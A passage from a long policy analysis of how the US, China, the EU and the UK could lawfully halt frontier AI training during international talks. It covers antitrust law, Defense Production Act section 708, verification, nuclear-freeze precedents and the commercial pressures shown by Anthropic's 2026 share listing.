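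Anthropic also began to test a limit on using AI to improve AI. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, its staff may use that model for safety and security work but not for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A halt on training alone would not cover such research, so the rule would be a useful addition to a standstill if outsiders could check it.

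No rival is known to have matched Anthropic's delay by early December. A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a flexible cap on how far AI could surpass humans. Developers would raise the cap as safety methods improved. According to UA.News, the two did not explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post hostile to Amodei's proposals.

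These pauses show that a developer can suspend a large run and restart it later, and that a delay need not ruin a company, since Anthropic's shares rose on the day of its announcement. But each company chose which work to stop and when to resume. Six weeks is also only about half as long as the 80-day injunction that American labour law allows. The pauses are good evidence that one firm will accept a short delay on its own terms, but they provide almost no evidence that competitors would stop together until the talks ended.

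The companies' motives also make a voluntary halt during talks unlikely. Three of the four pauses followed security incidents, so a bad enough accident might persuade several developers to stop at once. Talks with Beijing would give them no comparable reason. Amodei (2026), one of the chief executives whose consent a president would need, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One of his reasons was that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

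### Why a joint pause could be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. But they condemn a few kinds outright, including price-fixing and bare agreements to limit output, without asking why the companies acted. A joint pause is in form a promise by competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so Felstead thinks a court might well condemn it outright too.

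Safety may not be much of a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, saying Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead concedes that judges might be more sympathetic to a carefully monitored AI pause, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. A company's lawyers would still have to warn it about years of litigation, damages of three times the actual loss, and state attorneys general, who could sue even if the federal government did not.

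The terms that would make a pause work also make it legally riskier. Felstead shows this with a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause similar models.

| Version of the scheme | Antitrust risk | Would the others stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Perhaps not |
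| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, which triggers pauses | Medium | Probably, if the contracts have penalties |
| The companies sign a formal agreement with each other | High | Probably, if the agreement has penalties |

The payoff table suggests that a pause needs commitments, inspections and penalties, which are exactly what someone would look for to prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement.

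There are good reasons for the law's suspicion. During a joint pause, each member would save the cost of its next training run and could keep selling its current models without worrying that a competitor would soon release a better one. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's plan would help Anthropic and other large developers at the expense of new ones. This criticism applies more to permanent rules than to a halt of a few months, but companies would have an incentive to prolong a profitable halt.

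A binding order would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that stop to obey the law are not conspiring with each other. A voluntary agreement is therefore harder under antitrust law than an order, even though it looks easier politically.

### Lawful ways to coordinate

Amodei accepted in September that some forms of coordination would need government mediation or antitrust waivers. A president has no general power to waive the Sherman Act. The Justice Department can promise not to prosecute, but its promise does not bind states or private plaintiffs.

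The political climate was also unfavourable. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, had accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get rules that favoured it. Within days of the September essay, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express. An administration that shares those suspicions is unlikely to help the companies limit competition unless the president needs a halt for his own purposes.

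Informal government encouragement would not protect the companies from antitrust liability either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies had jointly bought surplus gasoline to support its price, and argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held that this approval gave no immunity, because Congress had set out a formal procedure and the companies had not used it. AI companies that agreed informally with the White House to stop training would be exposed in the same way.

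Lawyers have suggested several safer approaches. Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. ProMarket recommends this for a different AI alliance. Holland & Knight notes that a court would view an agreement to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently from a promise to slow down together. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives research joint ventures some protection, but its definition of a venture excludes most agreements that restrict members' other research, and a halt would consist almost entirely of such restrictions.

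Felstead wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to issue guidance on when a safety pause would get the more lenient test. On 23 February 2026, the two agencies opened an inquiry into collaborations between competitors, and the Mercatus Center and others sent comments. Guidance could reassure a nervous company, but judges would not have to follow it.

Competitors may also lobby together for a law that restricts them all, because the Supreme Court has exempted joint petitions to the government from antitrust liability since 1961. The developers could therefore safely ask Congress for a compulsory halt even if they could not agree to a voluntary one.

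### A government-sponsored agreement under section 708

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is the formal procedure that comes closest to a waiver. It lets the government bring competitors together to make a voluntary agreement and gives them a defence if someone later sues under federal or state antitrust law. An agreement to halt training would have to go through these steps:

1. The president, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for him, finds that conditions may pose "a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs".
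2. The official gets the attorney general's approval to consult the companies. The government announces the meetings, runs them and keeps a full transcript. It can close them to the public to protect secrets.
3. The official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress.
4. The attorney general, after consulting the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, finds that no less anticompetitive agreement would reasonably achieve the purpose, and that it could not reasonably be achieved without an agreement.

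The agreement can then last for up to five years, with both antitrust agencies monitoring it. A company that relies on the defence has to prove that it followed the rules and the agreement's terms. It loses the defence if a plaintiff shows that its purpose was to violate the antitrust laws. In an emergency, section 708 can also protect a company that broke a contract in order to carry out the agreement, which would help a developer that had promised customers a new model.

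This procedure can take months. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency held a public meeting on a medical-supply agreement on 21 May 2020, and the agreement took effect on 17 August. Officials might move faster with ten AI companies, especially if they prepared a draft before the talks opened.

It is uncertain whether a halt fits the section's purpose. The heading refers to preparedness programmes and to expanding production and supply, and the government has used the section to secure medical supplies and shipping. A halt would not produce or deliver anything. But the operative text is broader. It covers agreements "to help provide for the national defense" and doesn't require officials to find that anything is scarce, so it fits a halt better than the Act's power to allocate materials and facilities does.

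As with a compulsory order, officials could more easily justify the agreement by citing a danger to critical infrastructure than by citing the risk that the talks will fail.

The attorney general would also have to explain why separate pauses were not enough. Opponents would cite the pauses OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. The government could answer that those were short and partial, that no rival matched Anthropic's delay, and that companies have a reason to keep going unless everyone stops. This argument is probably the strongest part of the case for using section 708.

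An agreement would also leave fewer parties likely to sue than an order would. The companies that signed it would have no reason to, and a start-up that had not signed would benefit while its competitors paused. The likely plaintiffs are customers, chip suppliers and state attorneys general, who would first have to show that the pause had harmed them or their residents.

Section 708 would remain in force even if Congress let most of the Act lapse on 11 December. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists it, under its US Code number, among four provisions with no expiry date. The Act's definition of "national defense" is not among them, so after a lapse the government could still sponsor an agreement, but it might have to argue over the meaning of the term without the broad wording Congress has added since 1950.

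The greatest weakness of a voluntary agreement is that no company has to join. One refusal could lead the others to abandon it, because their halt would benefit the company that stayed out. Officials could reduce this risk by starting the halt only when every named developer has signed, and by having members post large deposits that they would lose if they restarted early. They could also remind a reluctant company that the president has compulsory powers over it, though that threat would work only if the company thought a court would uphold those powers.

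## Could other governments halt their developers, and would rivals believe it?

American developers would be more willing to pause if their Chinese competitors had to stop too, and a president would find the halt easier to defend at home. But China's government would need the power to stop its own companies, and each government would have to convince the other that its developers had stopped. Europe has fewer frontier developers, but an American halt would be incomplete if Google DeepMind's researchers in London could continue the work.

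### Filing a model in China

China's main rule on generative AI covers public services, not training. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA translation, 2023), which took effect in August 2023, exempt companies and research institutes that develop models without offering them to the Chinese public. A company that launches a public service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Inspectors can make the company explain its training data and how the algorithm works, and can suspend the service if the company breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem.

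By the end of October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services in China, 133 of them in the previous two months, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). They had also registered 955 applications that run on models already filed. If officials stopped accepting filings, companies could not lawfully launch new public chatbots.

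Such a freeze would barely affect training. Developers finish a model before they submit it, and the filing process then takes two to five months, according to Qian's *China's AI Landscape*, an analysis of more than 6,000 filings. The registry also lists model families rather than individual versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry, so the company could release a much better successor without a new filing. The registry omits military research and models that a company uses only internally.

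China's research-ethics rules apply more directly to development. Since December 2023, they have required a second review by outside experts before anyone develops a model that could mobilise public opinion. Officials could slow new projects by delaying those reviews, although the rules exist to protect research subjects and the public. Projects that have already passed can continue.

### Instructions without a published order

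Beijing often gets faster results by telling companies privately what it wants. In September 2025, the internet regulator told Alibaba, ByteDance and others to stop testing and cancel their orders for a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Inc. Russia. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips. The instruction came around the time of trade talks with the United States in Madrid, and one analyst thought it might serve as a bargaining tool. Beijing was therefore willing, during a negotiation, to make its AI developers give up chips they wanted, though it also hoped to help Chinese chipmakers.

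Officials used similar methods on models in 2026. That summer, the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, including unreleased ones, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*. The ministry later published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that these would cover models trained on "important data" that have at least 2 trillion parameters (weights) or rank among the world's top ten.

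Chinese companies began to adjust while the controls were still a draft. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their new models, and Alibaba kept the weights of its latest flagship private, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. The companies may also have had safety or commercial reasons. Even so, an American administration would struggle to get its companies to change this much just by proposing controls.

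### Ant Group, video games and AI companions

Three earlier interventions give a better idea of how a Chinese halt might work. On 2 November 2020, regulators summoned Jack Ma, who controlled the payments company Ant Group, together with its top executives. The next day, the Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's listing, two days before trading was due to start. Ant had expected to raise a record $35 billion, according to DW's *Shanghai stock exchange suspends record-breaking Ant IPO* (2020).

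The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* gave a brief legal explanation, telling Ant that it might no longer meet the listing conditions because of the meeting and changes in financial regulation. In a later statement, the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2021) said that Ant and its underwriters had decided to stop the share sale and refund investors, and that it supported them. An outsider reading that statement alone could mistake a government intervention for a company's own choice. Ant still had not listed in July 2023, when regulators fined it about 7.1 billion yuan. But the intervention stopped a share sale and left Ant's payment service running, so it is weak evidence that Beijing could stop a company's main work.

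China's freeze on new video games covered a whole industry, because nobody can sell a game there without a licence. The regulator approved none between July 2021 and April 2022. TechNode's *China resumes issuing new gaming licenses after 8 month freeze* (2022) describes companies cancelling projects and laying off staff, and cites a report that about 14,000 small gaming and related firms had closed by the end of 2021. Large companies survived but waited longer for some approvals. Hong Kong Free Press' *Chinese tech giant Tencent granted first video game licence in 18 months* (2022) reports that Tencent went that long without a major new licence.

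Beijing could therefore keep a freeze going for most of a year despite serious losses. In the United States, someone would probably have sued within days. But studios could still sell their existing games and write new ones during the freeze, and a freeze on AI filings would likewise let developers keep selling existing models and building new ones.

In July 2026, China's rules on humanlike AI services led companies to disable a popular product. The rules forbid providers to encourage emotional dependence and ban virtual partners for minors, but don't ban companions for adults. On 15 July, the day the rules took effect, Alibaba and ByteDance nevertheless removed the personas that users had built in their main apps. They blamed uncertainty about the rules, according to Yicai's *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features*. ByteDance's app, Doubao, had roughly 345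 million monthly users in March and Alibaba's Qwen had around 166 million, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*.

Large companies can therefore stop more than a Chinese rule requires when they aren't sure where its limits are. But Just Security found that smaller apps kept running. The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* reports that ByteDance also directed its users to a separate companion app of its own. During a training halt, a developer might similarly stop work in its best-known laboratory and continue it in a subsidiary.

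### The limits of Beijing's control

China had 10,740 companies working on large models, AI agents, robotics and related fields in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million*. Few of them could pay for a frontier training run, so a halt on the largest runs might need to reach only a dozen or so developers. A halt that covered fine-tuning or research would have to reach thousands.

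Chinese officials can act against small providers but may be slow to find them. In the first phase of a campaign that began in April 2026, they removed more than 14,000 AI products, some for failing to register, according to *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* in the state newspaper Global Times. This suggests that enforcement was energetic, but also that many products had reached the public without following the rules.

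Chinese local governments would have reasons to protect their developers. Five provinces and cities account for over 80% of the activity in Qian's data, and they compete for AI companies with subsidies. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward for filing a model from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan (about $7 million) for some foundation models. A city that had spent this money could publicly comply with Beijing's order but be lenient when inspecting its own companies.

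State bodies also build models, though private companies clearly lead at the frontier. Qian counted seven models by the IT group Inspur, five by China Telecom and three by China Mobile. Beijing could instruct a state-owned company more easily than a private one, but an American negotiator might worry that the state-owned company's researchers could move to a military project.

Open-weight models are harder to halt. Many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download and modify. A halt could stop the next release, but any company with enough chips, in China or elsewhere, could keep training the models already published. The draft export controls leave out open-source technology that is already public, which makes sense because nobody could recall it.

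### What the European Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It can demand documents, test a model and ask for access to its source code. It can also request that a developer comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores such a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

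The Commission's strongest powers depend on a company selling or supplying a model in Europe. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. A company that trained a model in France and kept it in the laboratory would have a good argument that the Commission could not stop it. The Act also excludes models used only for military, defence or national-security purposes.

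A lawyer for the Commission could point to Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks from "development" as well as from sale and use. Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat a model's life as starting with its main pre-training run and including later training by the same developer. The Commission might therefore have a respectable case for restricting reinforcement learning on a model already on sale. It would still have to show a breach or a serious risk, and talks with another country would not count as either.

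Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will exceed 10²⁵ operations. Because companies plan their computing in advance, officials may learn of a large training run before it finishes. That would help them enforce a halt ordered under another law.

The EU might be able to order a halt under Article 122 of its treaties, which lets national governments adopt emergency economic measures on a proposal from the Commission, without a vote in the European Parliament. In October 2022, they used it to cap electricity producers' revenues and reduce demand at peak times. The article is mainly about economic trouble and shortages, so a halt for diplomatic reasons would stretch its meaning badly. National security remains each country's own responsibility, and in practice an order to the French developer Mistral would probably have to come from its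 own government.

### What British ministers can do

The United Kingdom has no frontier AI law. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but it can't order a developer to stop.

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers very wide powers in an emergency, such as requisitioning property and prohibiting "specified activities", which could include training AI models. But the emergency has to threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, and a threat to security counts only if it comes from war or terrorism. The emergency must also have happened or be about to happen, and the need to act must be urgent. A model attacking hospitals might qualify, but the risk that international talks would fail almost certainly would not.

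The time limits also make a long halt awkward. Emergency regulations lapse after 30 days, and both Houses of Parliament must approve them within seven days of ministers presenting them. Ministers could make new regulations, but a six-month halt would take at least six sets. No government has used these powers since Parliament passed the Act, even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block or impose conditions on deals that threaten national security, whether for companies or technology. In July 2022, for example, ministers stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese firm. But the Act applies only when someone gains control of a company or an asset, so it doesn't cover a developer training its own model. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, too early for the Act to apply. Ministers might impose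 conditions on a start-up selling a large stake, but those conditions would have to address a risk created by the sale.

Parliament's ability to legislate quickly makes up for much of this. On Saturday 12 April 2025, it took a bill through both Houses and into law, letting ministers direct British Steel, whose Chinese owner was threatening to close its blast furnaces. A government with a majority could impose an AI halt within a week and expect it to survive, because British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament. This is probably the most secure route to a halt in any of the countries compared here, though it would cover only a small part of the world's frontier training.

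| Government | Most practical route to a halt | Would it reach internal training? | What could a rival see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Private instructions to leading companies | Yes, if they obey | Little, unless someone leaks the instructions |
| European Union | Emergency measures by national governments | Possibly, with a strained legal basis | A published regulation |
| United Kingdom | A new Act of Parliament | Yes | The Act and the debates on it |

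### What would convince a rival?

A foreign government would want to know that every covered company had stopped and that no state project had taken over the work. Published documents can help show that the companies had stopped. If the US government published its halt order, Chinese officials could see which firms and activities it covered. A developer that sued would have to describe its losses in sworn statements, perhaps including abandoned training runs, and its executives could be prosecuted for lying. Publicly traded companies would have to tell investors about a serious loss of business. Faking all of this across ten competing companies would be extremely difficult.

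Court filings would be incomplete, because developers would ask judges to keep technical details secret and no filing would describe classified work. The filings would also show Beijing how close a judge was to lifting the halt, so Chinese negotiators might believe that American companies had stopped but doubt that the halt would last another three months.

Beijing could order its main developers to halt in an afternoon, with little risk that a court would intervene. But it could also exempt one of them in private or lift the halt by telephone. American officials would notice if Chinese companies stopped releasing models, but this wouldn't prove that development had stopped. As the games freeze showed, companies can stop releasing products and keep developing them.

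Some information does leak out of China. Foreign journalists learned about the Nvidia instruction and the commerce ministry's meetings from people involved. A halt covering thousands of engineers would probably leak too, and so might a large violation, but a negotiator could not rely on leaks arriving in time. Beijing could make its halt more believable by publishing the order and giving up some discretion, for example by agreeing not to restart any site without notice.

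State projects are the hardest part for both countries. Barnett expects governments to resist opening military data centres to inspectors, and thinks they may be equally unwilling to reveal classified research. Even a government with no secret programme would have trouble proving that it had none. The United States would face this problem as much as China, since halting Google and OpenAI would not by itself stop work inside the Pentagon.

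Barnett thinks a government might struggle to recruit enough frontier researchers for a secret project without anyone noticing, because there are so few of them. The regular interviews he suggests could reveal whether several had moved to work they couldn't discuss, unless the state had recruited its team before the talks.

Inspectors could visit listed large data centres in each country and compare what they saw with computing records, electricity use and data from the monitoring equipment described earlier. Belfield compares such a system to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors already visit private factories. The United States passed a law in 1998 to admit them. Under that law, officials can seek a warrant if an owner refuses entry, but the president can turn down an inspection that might threaten national security. Getting an agreement on AI would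 probably require a similar exception, which either side could then use to hide a project.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61

The United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons as talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958. The Soviet Union stopped after two more tests in the first days of November. Each government announced its own decision without being bound by a treaty, and laboratories could continue designing and building weapons.

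The moratorium had no inspectors. Governments used seismographs to detect explosions and aircraft to collect radioactive dust. These methods worked well for tests in the atmosphere, but small underground explosions could look like earthquakes. In 1959, the American physicist Albert Latter and his colleagues calculated that a huge underground cavity might make an explosion look about 300 times smaller. No evidence has emerged that the Soviet Union cheated in this way, but American opponents of the moratorium cited the possibility.

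What the freeze covered was also disputed. American scientists secretly ran a few dozen experiments that released tiny amounts of nuclear energy, less than a pound of TNT would produce. Their government decided that these didn't count as tests. Developers under an AI halt would have similar arguments about whether small training runs count.

The moratorium lasted almost 34 months. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960, and the Soviet Union cited French testing when it announced in August 1961 that it would resume its own. It exploded a bomb on 1 September and carried out more than 50 tests in just over two months, so it had clearly prepared while the talks were going on. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but didn't test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. The Geneva talks ended without a treaty in January 1962. New talks in Moscow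 led in August 1963 to a ban on all tests except those underground, where cheating was hardest to detect.

### The interim deal with Iran, 2013–15

Iran and six world powers agreed on a much more detailed freeze in November 2013, and it took effect on 20 January 2014. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5% and agreed to dilute or convert the uranium it had enriched to nearly 20%. It didn't install more centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and it suspended important work on a reactor at Arak. In return, it received limited relief from sanctions, including $4.2 billion of its own frozen money. The money came in instalments, some of which depended on Iran's progress in diluting the uranium.

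Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency could visit the two enrichment sites every day. They also had access to the workshops that built centrifuges, which made it harder for Iran to equip a secret site. The agency reported regularly on whether Iran was complying.

The deal let Iran continue its "current" enrichment research, and this led to a dispute. In November 2014, inspectors found that Iran had fed uranium gas into a new type of centrifuge, and the two sides could disagree about whether this counted as current research. Iran stopped after the United States objected. The inspectors had found the problem while it involved one machine, so diplomats could settle it without ending the talks.

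The negotiators had hoped to finish within six months. They extended the deadline twice by several months and then by a few days at a time, and reached a full agreement on 14 July 2015, almost 18 months after the freeze began. The interim terms stayed in force until the full agreement replaced them in January 2016. President Trump withdrew from the full agreement in 2018, but by then the interim deal had already kept the freeze in place throughout the talks.

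### What changes when companies do the work

Both freezes show that a halt can last for more than a year of talks, and the Iranian one shows that inspectors can catch a small violation early. But in both cases, the governments controlled the work they had agreed to stop. President Dwight Eisenhower knew whether the United States had tested a bomb, whereas a president today might not know whether Meta had started a training run. The government would therefore have to inspect its own companies before it could honestly promise other governments a halt.

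Iran's government gave up enrichment and received the money itself, but in an AI halt the government would get the diplomatic benefit while companies lost sales and staff. A company that felt unfairly treated might look for a loophole even if its government wanted to comply. The other country might then find it difficult to tell from outside whether the company or the state had cheated.

However, private ownership could make violations easier to detect. A developer has a strong reason to report a competitor that restarts early, and employees can change jobs and talk. A state laboratory has no such competitors. This advantage would be greater in the United States than in China, because American whistleblowers can turn to journalists and courts.

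Violations would also be harder to detect in an AI halt than in the nuclear precedents. A nuclear test shakes the ground, and enrichment needs specialised machines that inspectors can count, but AI training uses the same chips as ordinary customer services. Without inspectors, rivals would therefore start with weaker evidence of an AI halt than they had of the test moratorium. The Iranian deal, which included inspections, is the better model.

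### A six-month halt with a four-month lead

How much a country can safely risk depends on its lead. Suppose one country is four months ahead and stops its developers for six months, while the other keeps working. The example makes several assumptions:

- The leading country makes no progress at all, including in research.
- One month of lead is the progress the rival makes in a month at full speed.
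- The rival learns nothing from the leader's models, and can overtake the leader without slowing down.
- The leader can restart immediately.

The remaining lead is four months minus the length of the halt multiplied by the rival's speed.

| Months into the halt | Rival at full speed | Rival at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Leader 2 months ahead | Leader 3 months ahead |
| 4 | Level | Leader 2 months ahead |
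| 6 | Leader 2 months behind | Leader 1 month ahead |

If the rival works at half speed, the leader keeps a quarter of its lead after six months, and the rival would need two more months to catch up. At two-thirds of its normal speed, the rival would catch up just as the six months ended. It might slow down that much if it were short of chips or had relied on copying the leader's newest models. A president who was unsure of the rival's speed would take a serious risk by promising the full six months.

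The outcome depends heavily on the assumptions. For simplicity, this comparison assumes that the leader and its rival normally progress at the same rate. If the leader's permitted research still produced a quarter of its normal progress, it would gain a month and a half. It would then finish half a month behind a full-speed rival, or two and a half months ahead of a half-speed one. If its companies needed an extra month to restart, they would lose another month against a full-speed rival. Overtaking may also be slower than catching up, because the rival would no longer have a better model to imitate.

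The same arithmetic applies if both countries agree to stop and one cheats. If the leading country discovered after two months that its rival had kept working at full speed, and restarted at once, it would still be two months ahead. If it took five months to find out, it would be a month behind. Inspectors would therefore have to find a large training run within weeks, though they could miss some small violations.

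## Would commercial, investor and electoral pressure break a pause?

Pressure at home could force a president to end a halt even if it was lawful and Beijing was convinced that American developers had stopped. Sceptics call a national halt politically untenable because they think American companies, investors and voters have too much at stake in AI to tolerate one for long.

Several pressures would build against a pause, at different speeds. Developers would lose expected sales from new models but would still have to pay for chips and service their debts. Share prices might fall, reducing the value of pension savings, and economic growth and tax receipts could weaken. Companies could spend heavily on lobbying and elections, and opponents of the pause would warn that China was catching up.

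Many of the best figures come from Anthropic, which published its finances in October 2026 before listing its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November. These are the company's own numbers, and there is no full-year audit for 2026 yet. They are still more trustworthy than an executive's remarks in an interview, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

### Sales that depend on new models

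More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Six months into a halt on training and releases, the company would have no models that new.

However, it would not lose 80% of its sales. Customers moved to the newest model because it was available, and most would probably keep using it if nothing replaced it. They would have more reason to leave if a competitor offered something better. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 47% in the third quarter, to an unaudited $16.96 billion, after more than doubling in the second. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models at a time when OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If he is right, a developer would lose much more by stopping alone than by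 stopping with its competitors.

An American halt would not bind Chinese developers. TechCentral.ie cites an Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by only about four months on average. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. On Vercel, a platform that sends customers' requests to different models, open models handled more than half of the text in August, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Customers seem to use cheap models for routine work and pay extra for the best ones. American developers could lose that extra revenue if Chinese companies kept training for six months.

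Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, gave a much gloomier forecast in June, when officials were restricting new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. He argued that developers recover a model's training costs in its first few months on general sale, and that the government's approach would "break the AI industry within three to six months", according to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*. The restrictions ended within weeks, too soon to test his forecast. He was also describing finished models that companies could not sell widely. A halt on training would cause the same problem for any model a company had trained but not yet released, while existing products would stay on sale.

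### Paying for chips that can't train

Developers book computing power years ahead, and many contracts require them to pay whether they use it or not. Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, while much of its infrastructure cost is fixed. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that slower growth could therefore strain its cash and raise the risk of default under its financing agreements, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

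Estimates of Anthropic's spending commitments differ because they count different contracts. TechCentral.ie gives at least $417 billion for chips and servers, excluding planned or cancellable contracts. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) counts up to $807 billion. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases as of 30 September, citing the revised prospectus. About half of the total falls due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

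Anthropic could avoid some of these bills, because from 2027 it can cancel its agreement to rent SpaceX's computing power on 90 days' notice. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the agreement will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. A developer that expected a long halt might give notice to save money, but it would then restart with fewer chips. SpaceX would lose a very large customer, which would give it a reason to lobby against the halt.

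The largest technology companies have even more money at stake. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported after first-quarter results. Not all of that money is for AI. The four companies could also pay for idle chips with revenue from advertising, software or retail, whereas nearly all of Anthropic's revenue comes from its AI tools.

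Even so, some large companies now need outside money. Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and SpaceX had signed a $40 billion deal to lease chips and servers, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Doubts about debt-funded AI spending had already contributed to a worldwide fall in technology shares that October. Losses could also spread quickly because the companies are closely connected. Google and Amazon, for example, each own part of Anthropic, supply its computing power and resell its models.

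### What Anthropic's shares did on 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced that the company would delay pre-training its next model, according to WPXI. Other news also affected the price, so the rise does not prove that investors will tolerate a pause.

*Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German investment article, lists three other influences. Investors were speculating that November revenue had beaten expectations, and an announcement about encryption was reportedly coming. The index company MSCI was also adding Anthropic to its global share indexes at the close of trading. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that funds tracking those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay.

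The October prospectus had apparently already disclosed this delay. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), the prospectus disclosed that Anthropic was putting off pre-training a frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft.

The timing of the rise does not show what caused it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports a gain of roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The rest of the gain came later in the day, when investors already knew about the delay. But rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend, so they could also have influenced the opening price. At most, the day's trading shows that a six-week delay did not frighten investors.

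In October, some current and prospective investors cut their estimates of Anthropic's value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed financial details at an investor event. The estimates come from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, and technology shares were falling generally. Still, if a slowdown in Anthropic's growth to 45% in a quarter could contribute to a $500 billion cut, investors would probably react badly to two quarters with no growth.

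Anthropic was still a private company when Fable 5 was withdrawn in June, so there was no share price to study. Its revenue suggests that it could manage without its latest products for a few weeks. Its two newest models were unavailable for the last 18 days of the second quarter, yet revenue for the quarter reached $11.56 billion, more than twice the first quarter's.

Shareholders unhappy about a halt could not easily replace the people who obeyed it. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and its legal form requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta. But investors can sell their shares, and a low share price makes it harder for a company to raise money or keep staff it pays partly in shares.

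A fall in AI shares would also hurt people who never chose to invest in AI, because pension funds hold shares through the same indexes. Suppose a fund keeps 60% of its money in shares, and 30% of that is in AI-dependent companies. If those companies lost 20% of their value, the fund would lose 3.6%, or $3,600 for someone with $100,000 saved. The loss might reverse when the halt ended, but people about to retire would not want to wait for that.

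### Growth and tax receipts

Spending on data centres is now large enough to affect American growth. The four companies plan to increase their spending by about $315 billion in 2026, roughly 1% of annual American output. The contribution to growth is smaller, because the companies build some data centres abroad and import many of the chips.

Companies could keep building data centers during a halt on training, but they might build less if they doubted they could use the capacity. If the four companies postponed a quarter of their planned spending for six months, their suppliers would lose about $90 billion in orders. That is about 0.6% of American output over the same period, before subtracting imports. Construction workers and equipment makers would feel the loss first, and they are spread across many more congressional districts than AI researchers are.

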